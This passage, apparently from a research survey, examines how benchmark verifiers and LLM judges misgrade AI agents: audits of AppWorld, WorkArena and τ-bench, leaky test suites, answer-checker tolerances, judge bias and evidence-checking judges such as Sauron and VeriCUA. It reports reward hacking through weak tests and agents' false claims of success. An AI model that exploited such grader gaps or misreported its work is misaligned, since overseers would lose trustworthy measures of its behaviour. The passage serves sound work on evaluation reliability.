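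The cause is probably timing. A drop-down registers a change as soon as someone picks an option, but a text box registers one only when the cursor leaves it. If the text box comes last, the cursor leaves when the policy clicks the submit button, and the new page erases the flag before the verifier can read it. A repaired verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

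Neither benchmark had any confirmed false positives among runs with omissions or wrong values. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 of these runs. WorkArena's verifiers rejected 84 of 93, and in the other 9 the omitted field already had the right value by default, so the saved record was correct. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another recipient or amount.

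These numbers don't estimate how often verifiers make mistakes in practice, because Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the verifiers' code. Different versions of a template also almost always got the same verdict, so the six AppWorld false positives are closer to two independent findings than to six.

An earlier version of the audit wrongly counted 9 more WorkArena runs as confirmed false positives, because the audit's own software had overwritten the serial numbers that the verifier expected. A later test reproduced the overwriting in exactly those 9 runs, and Abrich withdrew the experiment.

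### What this kind of audit requires

Abrich lists six requirements:

1. **Resettable starting states.** Each run must start from the same relevant values, without interference from other runs.
2. **A reference solution.** The verifier has to accept it, or there is no correct run to edit.
3. **Access to the actions through code.** The auditor needs to edit and replay them.
4. **A deterministic verifier.** The auditor must be able to call it unmodified and also test a patched copy. Any part that uses a language-model judge needs separate treatment.
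5. **Independent evidence about the state.** It can't rest on the verifier's own assertions, and it must be enough to confirm the particular error under test.
6. **A fixed specification.** What the verifier expects must stay the same throughout the audit.

The unusable hardware pairs didn't meet the first requirement. The fifth requirement left 33 AppWorld passes unconfirmed, because a count of writes can prove that a duplicate exists but not that two databases contain the same values.

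If the environment is deterministic, the final state need not have been stored, because replaying the stored actions can rebuild it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used replay to correct 4,320 runs on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The τ-bench grader works out the correct final database by running the reference solution, and it doesn't restore the agent's database afterwards. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again after grading. But Chen's software graded each run a second time after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that had changed nothing could pass the database check.

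Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database cut the number of database passes from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The first-place model dropped to third, although its original lead was too small to mean much. There is good reason to trust the new grades, since all 33,402 tool outputs in the replay matched the stored ones character for character, and the 137 runs that the bug couldn't have affected kept their old grades.

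### Defects in other official verifiers

Mistakes like these are common even in benchmarks that experts built carefully. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) developed a system that writes verifiers automatically, and they also audited existing ones. They ran the official verifiers on attempts designed to expose errors, such as a correct solution with one step missing or a corrupted output file. The table lists the defects these runs confirmed in five benchmarks graded by programs.

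| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | Accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 57 of 146 | Accepted a run with a missing step or wrong value, or couldn't distinguish a correct database from an untouched one |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | Gave full marks to a reference code change with one piece removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 | Accepted defective output |
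| TB-Science 0.1 | 3 of 70 | Accepted defective output |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the attempts differed between benchmarks. The last two rows probably look better than they should. The researchers could complete the test on only 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 TB-Science tasks, and they damaged the outputs in generic ways without looking for weak points in the verifiers' code.

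Some of the defects in Agents' Last Exam are extreme. One evaluator gives full marks for a data-processing task even when every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another passes a survival analysis in which random numbers have replaced the survival times. Evaluators also fail correct work, including one that gives zero to standard syntax for a common job scheduler.

Finding a suspicious line of code is easier than confirming a defect. An AI auditor reported 723 possible defects in Agents' Last Exam, and only 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. Zhang and colleagues then tested 70 by running examples, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Almost all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

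Comparing databases can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing if the correct run leaves the database unchanged, as it does in 24 of the τ²-bench tasks. On 23 of these tasks the verifier has no other check, so an agent that does nothing earns full marks.

Because a trace may not match the state, Zhang and colleagues instruct their system to rely on the database rather than the trace whenever the database contains the relevant evidence. In one example, they took a successful run of a banking task in which the agent must verify a customer's identity, and removed the step that records the verification. A verifier written without their instructions still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. A verifier written with the instructions checked for the database record and rejected the run.

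### Weak tests and brittle answer matching

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for weak tests in programming tasks by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect solutions that would pass them. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. These samples are small, and the 49 SWE-bench tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

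A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out as random noise would. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. Zhang trained one version of a small model with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra ones, and an audit found that 47.57% of these were wrong. The rest can't all be counted as wrong, because the extra tests can be faulty too.

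After 400 training steps, the model trained on the weak tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind on new tasks. Zhang found that the model made the same mistakes before training and that they didn't become more common. This is reassuring for short runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but a more capable model might learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review, so even reviewers who can see the code and tests don't always agree on what is wrong.

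Answer-key checkers have simpler faults. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct maths answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one popular checker's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, which should be easy to fix.

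One of the four also accepted wrong answers. It treats a number *x* as equal to the correct answer *g* if they differ by no more than 0.01%, or

|*x* − *g*| ≤ 10⁻⁴ · |*g*|.

That tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but it also allows 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct number was 10,000 or higher. Requiring exact equality for whole numbers would remove the error.

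Repairs can introduce new mistakes, so they need testing too. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 weak SWE-bench tasks, and an AI judge approved the repairs for 10 of them. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six failed on the known correct solution and only one worked as intended. The improved procedure runs every new test on the correct solution before the judge reviews it, which caught 65 faulty tests out of 105. After retries, 9 of the 11 tasks had new tests that accepted the correct solution and that the judge predicted would block the wrong ones.

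## Why a judged answer has no state to check it against

Abrich could prove that AppWorld's tests were wrong because the database held four payment requests when the task called for three. A judged answer seems to allow no such proof, for the following reasons:

1. To show that a grade is wrong, an auditor needs evidence about the work that doesn't come from the grader.
2. When a rollout changes software or data, the final state provides that evidence. The database holds four requests whatever the verifier decided.
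3. A medical answer or an essay changes nothing outside itself. Afterwards there is only the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the judge's output.
4. The judge's output can't confirm itself, and the prompt, answer and rubric don't contain the correct verdicts. Someone has to work those out.
5. Working them out is another judgement, which can go wrong just as the judge's did.
6. So no stored state can show whether the reward was right.

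State is less conclusive than this argument implies, because a database records only what happened, and people have to decide what should have happened. The fourth request is a mistake only because nobody asked for it. But people can write that expectation down once, and anyone can then compare it with the database, whereas a judge has to interpret the rubric again for every answer.

Some judgements are less doubtful than others, which the argument also leaves out. The answer is a stored record too, and some criteria can be checked against it. If the rubric requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents and the answer never mentions a dose, anyone who reads it can see that a passing verdict is wrong. But careful readers may disagree about whether the answer explains the danger clearly, and reading it cannot show whether 150 milliequivalents is a safe dose for this patient.

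Under the rubric, the judge only has to check the answer's wording for the recommended dose, so it is easy to overlook the medical question of whether that dose is safe. Whoever wrote the reference answer had already decided that 150 was right, and nothing in the rollout or the grading tests that decision.

### The audit requirements, applied to an answer and an essay

Abrich's six requirements for an audit help to locate what is missing.

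| Requirement | Medical answer | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable starting state | Met: the prompt is the whole starting state | Met |
| Reference solution | Often met: clinicians approved HealthBench's reference answers | Partly met: a writer can supply a good essay, but a very different one may be as good |
| Access to the actions | Met: an auditor can edit the text | Met |
| Deterministic verifier | Nearly met with the right settings | Nearly met with the right settings |
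| Independent evidence about the state | Not met: no record shows what the advice would do to the patient | Not met: no record of quality exists apart from readers' opinions |
| Fixed specification | Met only while both the rubric and the judge stay the same | Harder to meet, because words like "engaging" leave more to the judge |

How consistently an AI judge repeats its verdict depends mostly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

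A fixed specification is harder to guarantee when the judge is another company's product. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs from the same provider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another judge became unavailable partway through the study. A developer can avoid both problems by running its own copy of an open-weight judge.

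The remaining requirement is independent evidence, which no choice of settings or software can supply. In the AppWorld audit, separate code read the database to confirm that a planted error had done something wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific claims and had to use people for this check. Some edits made a claim broader than its evidence, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more confident, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". Control edits changed only the wording or format. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, with a required agreement of at least 0.75, because using a model to decide would have meant testing models against a model's opinion.

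The researchers measured how likely each of seven judges was to keep its verdict after a harmless edit, and how likely it was to change its verdict after an edit that should change it. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so neither number means much alone. When set to be stable, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected edits that made a claim broader about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more confident.

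Planted errors are an exception to the argument, because an auditor can know that an edit made an answer worse without knowing how good the answer was. Changing the recommended dose from 150 to 780 makes the bicarbonate answer worse on any reasonable view, so a judge that doesn't lower the score has made a mistake. But this method works only for edits whose effect people agree on. It measures how often a judge misses a certain kind of error, but can't identify which of the policy's own answers got the wrong reward.

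### What the log of a grading contains

A developer can store the prompt, the response, the rubric, the judge's exact version, every verdict and every explanation. This log makes clerical errors easy to find. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment in which software couldn't extract a full set of verdicts from the judge's output for 30 of 210 answers. If a training system gave such answers zero without reporting the failure, the developer could find the error in the log.

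*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) distinguishes keeping records of the judging, such as failed extractions and intermediate verdicts, from testing whether the judgements are valid. Testing validity requires labelled answers to compare the verdicts with, because a log can be complete even if every verdict in it is wrong.

For example, suppose a judge uses the shortened bicarbonate rubric to grade two answers that recommend the right dose, avoid the overdose and leave out the interpretation of the base deficit. One multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780. The other gives 780 as the result of the standard formula without showing the multiplication, but the judge still credits it with showing the calculation.

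| Criterion and weight | Answer with the multiplication | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents (5) | True | True |
| Shows the calculation (3) | True | True, wrongly |
| Interprets the base deficit (2) | False | False |
| Allows all 780 at once (−4) | False | False |
| Reward in the log | 12/14 | 12/14 |
| Reward deserved | 12/14 | 9/14 |

The log records the same verdicts and reward for both answers, so GRPO would reinforce them equally. A reader of the stored answers can see that one lacks the multiplication. But another reader could reasonably argue that naming the formula and its result is enough to show a calculation, and nothing in the log would settle the dispute. Rewriting the criterion to require the three numbers would settle it for future answers. Developers can often replace a matter of opinion with something a reader can check, although a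 criterion like "explains the danger clearly" would lose much of its purpose if rewritten this way.

#### Statistics computed from the log

A pattern across thousands of verdicts might reveal a bad judge even if no single verdict does. Zhu tested this with answers whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Each answer included some claims from a checklist of ten scientific claims and left out the others or replaced them with similar-sounding sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present. For the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

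Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic that exam designers use to measure whether the items on a test tend to rank people the same way. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a developer could not have used it to tell this judge from one that never made a mistake. This is because the data come from one judge with one set of instructions, which mixes the judge's errors with real differences between answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

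Zhu points out that the close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the statistic to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were clustered in a way that raised it again. Someone who has only the log can't tell which of these has happened.

Once the correct verdicts are available, a developer can use the same data to see where the judge errs. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the developer would know which criteria to rewrite first.

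#### The judge's explanation

The log may also include the judge's reasons, which look like evidence for the verdict but may not be reliable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by asking judges to compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries stayed the same and only their labels changed. Some labels named the true sources, some had the sources swapped, and some were official-looking badges with no information. The rankings and explanations both shifted with the labels. If a judge's explanation can change when only a label has changed, it isn't a reliable account of why the judge chose as it did.

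Judges can also give reasons for opposite conclusions. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met, all three judges in the reference panel marked it as unmet, and both sides explained their verdicts.

A judge's explanation helps when it points to something a reader can check. If the judge quotes the sentence where the answer supposedly gives a calculation, a reader can see whether that sentence exists and what it contains. That sentence is the evidence, and the explanation only makes it quicker to find.

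### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, graded with a rubric *R*,

*J*(*x*, *y*, *R*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *B*(*y*) + *ε*.

Here *r* is the answer's true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that answer, and *ε* is noise that varies from one grading to the next. If the judge always gives credit for the multiplication to the bicarbonate answer that lacks it, *r* is 9/14 and *B* is 3/14 for that answer. For the answer that includes the multiplication, *r* is 12/14 and *B* is zero.

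Grading an answer many times and averaging the scores removes the noise and leaves *r* + *B*, which is 12/14 for both answers. That total is equally consistent with a quality of 12/14 and no bias, a quality of 9/14 and a bias of 3/14, or any other pair with the same sum. More repetitions make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't separate quality from bias.

Wang and colleagues accept that true quality can't be observed. Even in experiments where they add a known bias to the reward, they use an ordinary judge's score as their "clean" working reference. The formula also assumes that an answer has one true quality, which is more plausible for a drug dose than for an essay that some good readers love and others dislike.

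#### Asking the same judge again

A judge can be consistent and still biased, as one that always picked the first answer would be. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, partly by having them choose between two answers and then swapping the order, and found some that were both highly consistent and clearly biased. On their measure of position bias, 0 means neither position has an advantage and 0.5 means the same position always wins. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, although both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95.

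Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring shows the same thing. Nine of the 12 judges reached a standard threshold for self-consistency with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who compared only correlations would have missed the difference. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and contain errors, but those errors don't affect the 219-point gap between judges.

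A uniformly harsh judge does no damage under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the harshness. The harmful errors are those that affect some answers to a prompt more than others. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores gives a rough idea of their size, expressed here as standard deviations:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt that the judges shared | 117 points |
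| Differences in the judges' overall harshness | 64 points |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 59 points |
| Changes when the same judge scored the same essay again | 43 points |

Repetition reduces only the last of these. The disagreements about particular essays are half as large as the differences the judges shared, and they can change which answer GRPO reinforces. Even the shared differences may partly reflect a bias common to all the judges rather than quality.

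#### Asking other judges

If different judges made independent mistakes, a panel could cancel most of them out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent they are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

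*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%.

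These figures come from short classification questions, and errors on long answers may be more strongly or more weakly correlated. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Agreement in a panel is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, but much less than the number of judges suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel combined models from three developers, describe it as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

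### Evidence from outside the log

An auditor can't separate quality from bias using the log alone, so they need other evidence. For factual claims, this may be easy to get. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write short biographies while a critic model looked for the claim most likely to be false. An external check then compared that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic earned the reward; otherwise, the policy did. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, false claims per biography fell from about 12 to 3, while true ones rose slightly. A competing method that checked every claim did slightly worse and needed almost six times as many checks.

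Wikipedia serves as an independent record here, like the database in AppWorld, because its contents don't depend on what a judge thinks of the biography. It is equally good evidence even though the rollout didn't produce it. So the argument is wrong if it means that open-ended writing can never be checked independently. But this check covers only whether the claims are true, so a biography made up of accurate trivia would pass. In the bicarbonate question, someone could look up the formula and the usual guidelines, but applying them to this man would still take clinical judgement.

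#### A judge that can't see the picture

Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge doesn't receive it. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 50,248 examples to answer questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each example, using the image, question and reference answer. The rubrics included criteria for visual faithfulness, meaning whether an answer describes what the image shows. During training, the judge received the model's answer and one criterion at a time, but never the image.

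Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 45 and Gemini misreads it as 40. The criterion then requires an answer of 40. The judge fails a policy that reads the chart correctly and passes one that repeats Gemini's mistake. Judging more carefully wouldn't help, because the judge applied the criterion correctly both times. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can pass directly into the reward. Their judge was a vision-language model, so it presumably could have examined the images too.

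The dataset includes the images, so an auditor can look at the chart and prove the mistake. The medical judge similarly relies on a reference answer for the right dose, but an auditor has no equivalent record of the patient's best treatment to check that answer against.

A reward can teach something useful even if nobody can confirm each part of it. Tian and colleagues compared their rubric method with training that rewarded only the final answer. The rubrics raised the average score from 66.25 to 68.04 on general and academic tests, and from 61.94 to 62.45 on tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic. These tests measure accuracy, so the gains don't depend on the training judge's opinion. Most of the rubrics' criteria were probably right.

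#### Experts as a substitute for state

Experts can label a sample of answers to estimate the judge's error rate. Unlike repeated verdicts from the judge, their labels are independent of it. The sample doesn't have to be large. With 400 randomly chosen and correctly labelled verdicts, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The estimate applies only to the kind of answers in the sample, so it can become outdated as training changes the policy.

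The harder problem is that experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, two to five physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely help, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

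Physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were favorable, but a weaker pattern remained when they left the case in question out of that calculation. This can be a problem for GRPO training, because the answers in a group often differ only slightly, so their ranking may depend on the cases where experts disagree most.

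Some disagreement comes from the questions themselves. When a question lacked necessary context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for clear questions. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Writers can supply missing context, but these flaws account for only about 3% of the variation.

Expert labels can expose a judge that makes frequent or one-sided mistakes. They become less useful once the judge agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, which is roughly where HealthBench placed GPT-4.1. Beyond that point, a disagreement between the judge and one physician doesn't show which is wrong.

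#### Waiting for the outcome

An outcome could sometimes settle a question that experts can't. An election forecast is open-ended when a policy writes it, but after the vote anyone can check whether it was right.

Medical advice is much harder to grade by its outcome. Most HealthBench conversations involve no real patient whose recovery could be tracked. Even with a real patient, GRPO needs scores for perhaps 16 answers to the same question, and the patient can receive only one treatment. A patient can also recover after bad advice or die after good advice. Hospitals could compare average outcomes across many patients, which would give strong evidence about a policy's advice as a whole. But that evidence would arrive months later and wouldn't grade individual answers.

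### From answer keys to style

The amount of outside evidence varies so much between criteria that placing them on a scale is more accurate than dividing tasks into verifiable and unverifiable ones.

| Kind of criterion | Example | What a checker can consult | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The formula gives 780 | The key | Whether the key is right |
| Quoted source | The report quotes a guideline accurately | The guideline | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
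| Factual claim | The biography gives the right birthplace | Reference works | Which source to trust, and whether the claim matters |
| Advice | The patient should get 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Guidelines, experts and occasionally outcomes | How general evidence applies to this patient |
| Style | The essay's opening is engaging | Readers' reactions | Whose reactions count |

A single answer, like the one about bicarbonate, usually has criteria from several rows. Visual faithfulness belongs next to quoted sources, because anyone can settle most disputes by looking at the image.

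Style has the least to do with any record, but in one respect it is easier to check than advice. If an engaging opening is one that readers enjoy, asking a good sample of readers measures that quality directly. Polling physicians doesn't directly measure whether a drug dose is right, because they could all be wrong about its effect on the patient.

Stored material can therefore show whether some judged rewards were right, so the original conclusion that no stored state can do this is too broad. The text of the answer plainly settles some criteria, and a preserved source or image can settle others. But when a verdict depends on a disputed interpretation, or on facts that the stored material doesn't establish, no record of the rollout or its grading can show that the verdict was right. Someone has to collect new evidence from outside. Developers can do this for a sample of answers and estimate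 how often the judge is wrong, but at around 240 verdicts per medical question, as in RubricHub, they can't do it for more than a tiny fraction of the verdicts that train the policy.

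## Tasks that leave files and records but still need judgement

Agents often do work that leaves more behind than an essay does, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a sent email. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. But there is also the saved report, a set of stored budget figures and a trace of 51 events. The rubric has 30 criteria, and the evidence for them is in different places:

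| Criterion | Where the evidence is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | State: the stored goal is $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data | State: the report says $1,147. Trace: the retrieved data say $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trace: the lookup came before the report | Met |

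The report looks fine on its own, but comparing it with the account data shows a mismatch as obvious as the extra payment request in AppWorld.

Tasks like this are semi-verifiable, meaning a program can check some requirements but others need judgement. A program could compare the two totals, but it couldn't decide whether the report explains the overspending clearly. Developers often give the whole rubric to an AI judge, which can use the files and records as evidence if it has access to them.

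### How Gandalf inspects the agent's files

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, built a judge called Gandalf that is itself an agent. It grades a rollout in five steps:

1. After the rollout ends, Gandalf copies the agent's workspace. The judge runs under a separate user account and can't change the original files.
2. The judge receives the task, the criteria without their weights, and the agent's final message. Developers can add general guidance, such as accounting conventions.
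3. For each criterion, the judge decides which files to open and which commands to run. It can read a spreadsheet's formulas as well as the numbers they produce.
4. It returns a verdict of met or unmet, with its reasoning and the evidence it checked.
5. If a verdict is missing or unreadable, Gandalf asks again about that criterion only.

To test Gandalf and other judges, Dücker and colleagues created BankerVerifierBench. It has 24 investment-banking tasks of a kind that takes a banker about five hours, each with the files one agent produced. Two bankers independently graded all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. About two thirds of the criteria were met, so two people who marked that share at random would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders filled:

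*κ* = (0.921 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.82.

The bankers disagreed on 7.9% of criteria, and a senior reviewer settled those disagreements. The physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas studied disagreed more often, in 22.5% of cases. The bankers may have disagreed less partly because they had files to look at, although the tasks and the number of graders also differed.

#### What F1 measures here

Because 66.3% of the criteria were met, a judge that always answers "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore report F1 for detecting unmet criteria. Precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the unmet criteria that it finds. F1 combines them:

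F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of zero. Gandalf, using Gemini 3 Flash, found about 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 111 that were met. Its precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.86.

Archipelago, a judge that reads text extracted from the changed files without opening them, scored 0.852, almost the same as Gandalf's 0.864. But on a second set of tasks, in which agents sent messages and managed calendars, Archipelago got 21.8% of the criteria wrong, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf. Extracted text seems to be enough for judging many reports, but it can miss what an agent's tools did outside those files.

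### How Sauron checks claims and keeps receipts

A judge with access to the right file can still misread it or overlook the relevant part. Sanayei and colleagues designed their judge, Sauron, so that one model call looks for evidence and separate checks test what it finds. The Amazon total shows how this works:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria go together because both depend on the Chase account data.
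2. An investigator, which is a larger model with search tools, looks through the state and the trace. Each search returns a limited amount of text, so the investigator never has to read the whole trace at once. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of its source.
4. Sauron retrieves the source again and checks the claim. A program compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
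5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if the verified claims support it.
6. Sauron saves a receipt with the verdict, the reasoning, the verified claims and their locations.

Anyone who doubts the verdict on the Amazon total can use the receipt to look up both numbers. In the same example, Sauron can't retrieve the source cited for a claim that the agent emailed the report, so it rejects the claim.

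If the investigator runs out of time or searches, Sauron marks any undecided criterion as unmet and notes that the evidence is missing. The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones and computers, can answer "unknown" instead. It separates attested evidence, such as a file or a database record, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's own report that it has finished. The judge can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement is met. When it has access to the live system, it needs one piece of lasting evidence, such as a saved file, to mark a requirement as met and two separate checks to mark it as unmet.

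On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, VeriCUA gave a verdict on 82% of runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts matched those of the benchmark's official program. It wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs, half the rate of a judge that assessed the recorded run in one pass. Across three benchmarks, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. The official programs may contain mistakes, so some of VeriCUA's apparent errors may be correct verdicts.

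### What the judges saw in each study

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 criteria. Two people graded every criterion and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. F1 again measures how well a judge detects unmet criteria. The table gives results for three of the judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | Evidence besides the user's request | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
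|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final reply, state and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 |
| Gandalf | Final reply and state | 0.92 | 43 | 78 |
| Autorubric | Final reply | 0.65 | 131 | 557 |

About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so a judge that rejected everything would score 0.46, not far below Autorubric. Autorubric mostly erred by not crediting work that the agent had done, although a judge that reads only the reply might be expected to believe whatever the agent claims. These errors make sense if many replies are as short as the one in the budget example, which gives no figures to check.

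The 0.65 applies only to text-based judges that see just the reply. In Dücker and colleagues' study, Autorubric read the full trace, including everything the agent's tools returned, but couldn't open the files. It got 11.1% of the banking criteria wrong, close to Gandalf's 9.2%. In Sanayei and colleagues' study, it got 26.6% wrong. The tasks and models differed between the studies, but Autorubric also did well with the full trace on Dücker and colleagues' message and calendar tasks, where it got 7.6% wrong.

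Gandalf also had different evidence in the two studies. Dücker and colleagues gave it the trace on the banking tasks, but Sanayei and colleagues didn't in their main comparison. Some of Sauron's 0.04 lead may therefore come from having more evidence rather than from checking its claims. The lead was 0.07 on criteria about how the agent worked and 0.03 on criteria about the outcome.

An experiment with parts of Sauron switched off supports this. On 860 test decisions, many of which depended on the trace, F1 fell by 0.15 when Sauron had no access to the trace and by only 0.03 when it did not check claims. Giving a judge the right evidence seems to matter more than making it double-check what it finds.

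### Programs compared with a judge that reads screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grades tasks with programs that inspect the state directly. It contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task. People also graded 120 completed runs. The programs agreed with the human graders on whether the task had succeeded in 113 of those runs, and an AI judge agreed in 95.

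The judge read the log of the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to matter, and looked at their screenshots. It could ask for more screenshots, but it couldn't inspect the application's state. In one example, the agent was supposed to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the workbook can detect that the second cell is empty. A judge like Gandalf could have opened the workbook too, so the example shows a limit of screenshots more than a limit of AI judges.

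The choice of tasks also favored the programs, since the 113 out of 120 applies to tasks chosen because programs could check them. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because at least one criterion needed visual judgement. In a diagram, for instance, a program may find an arrow and two boxes in the file but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them as intended.

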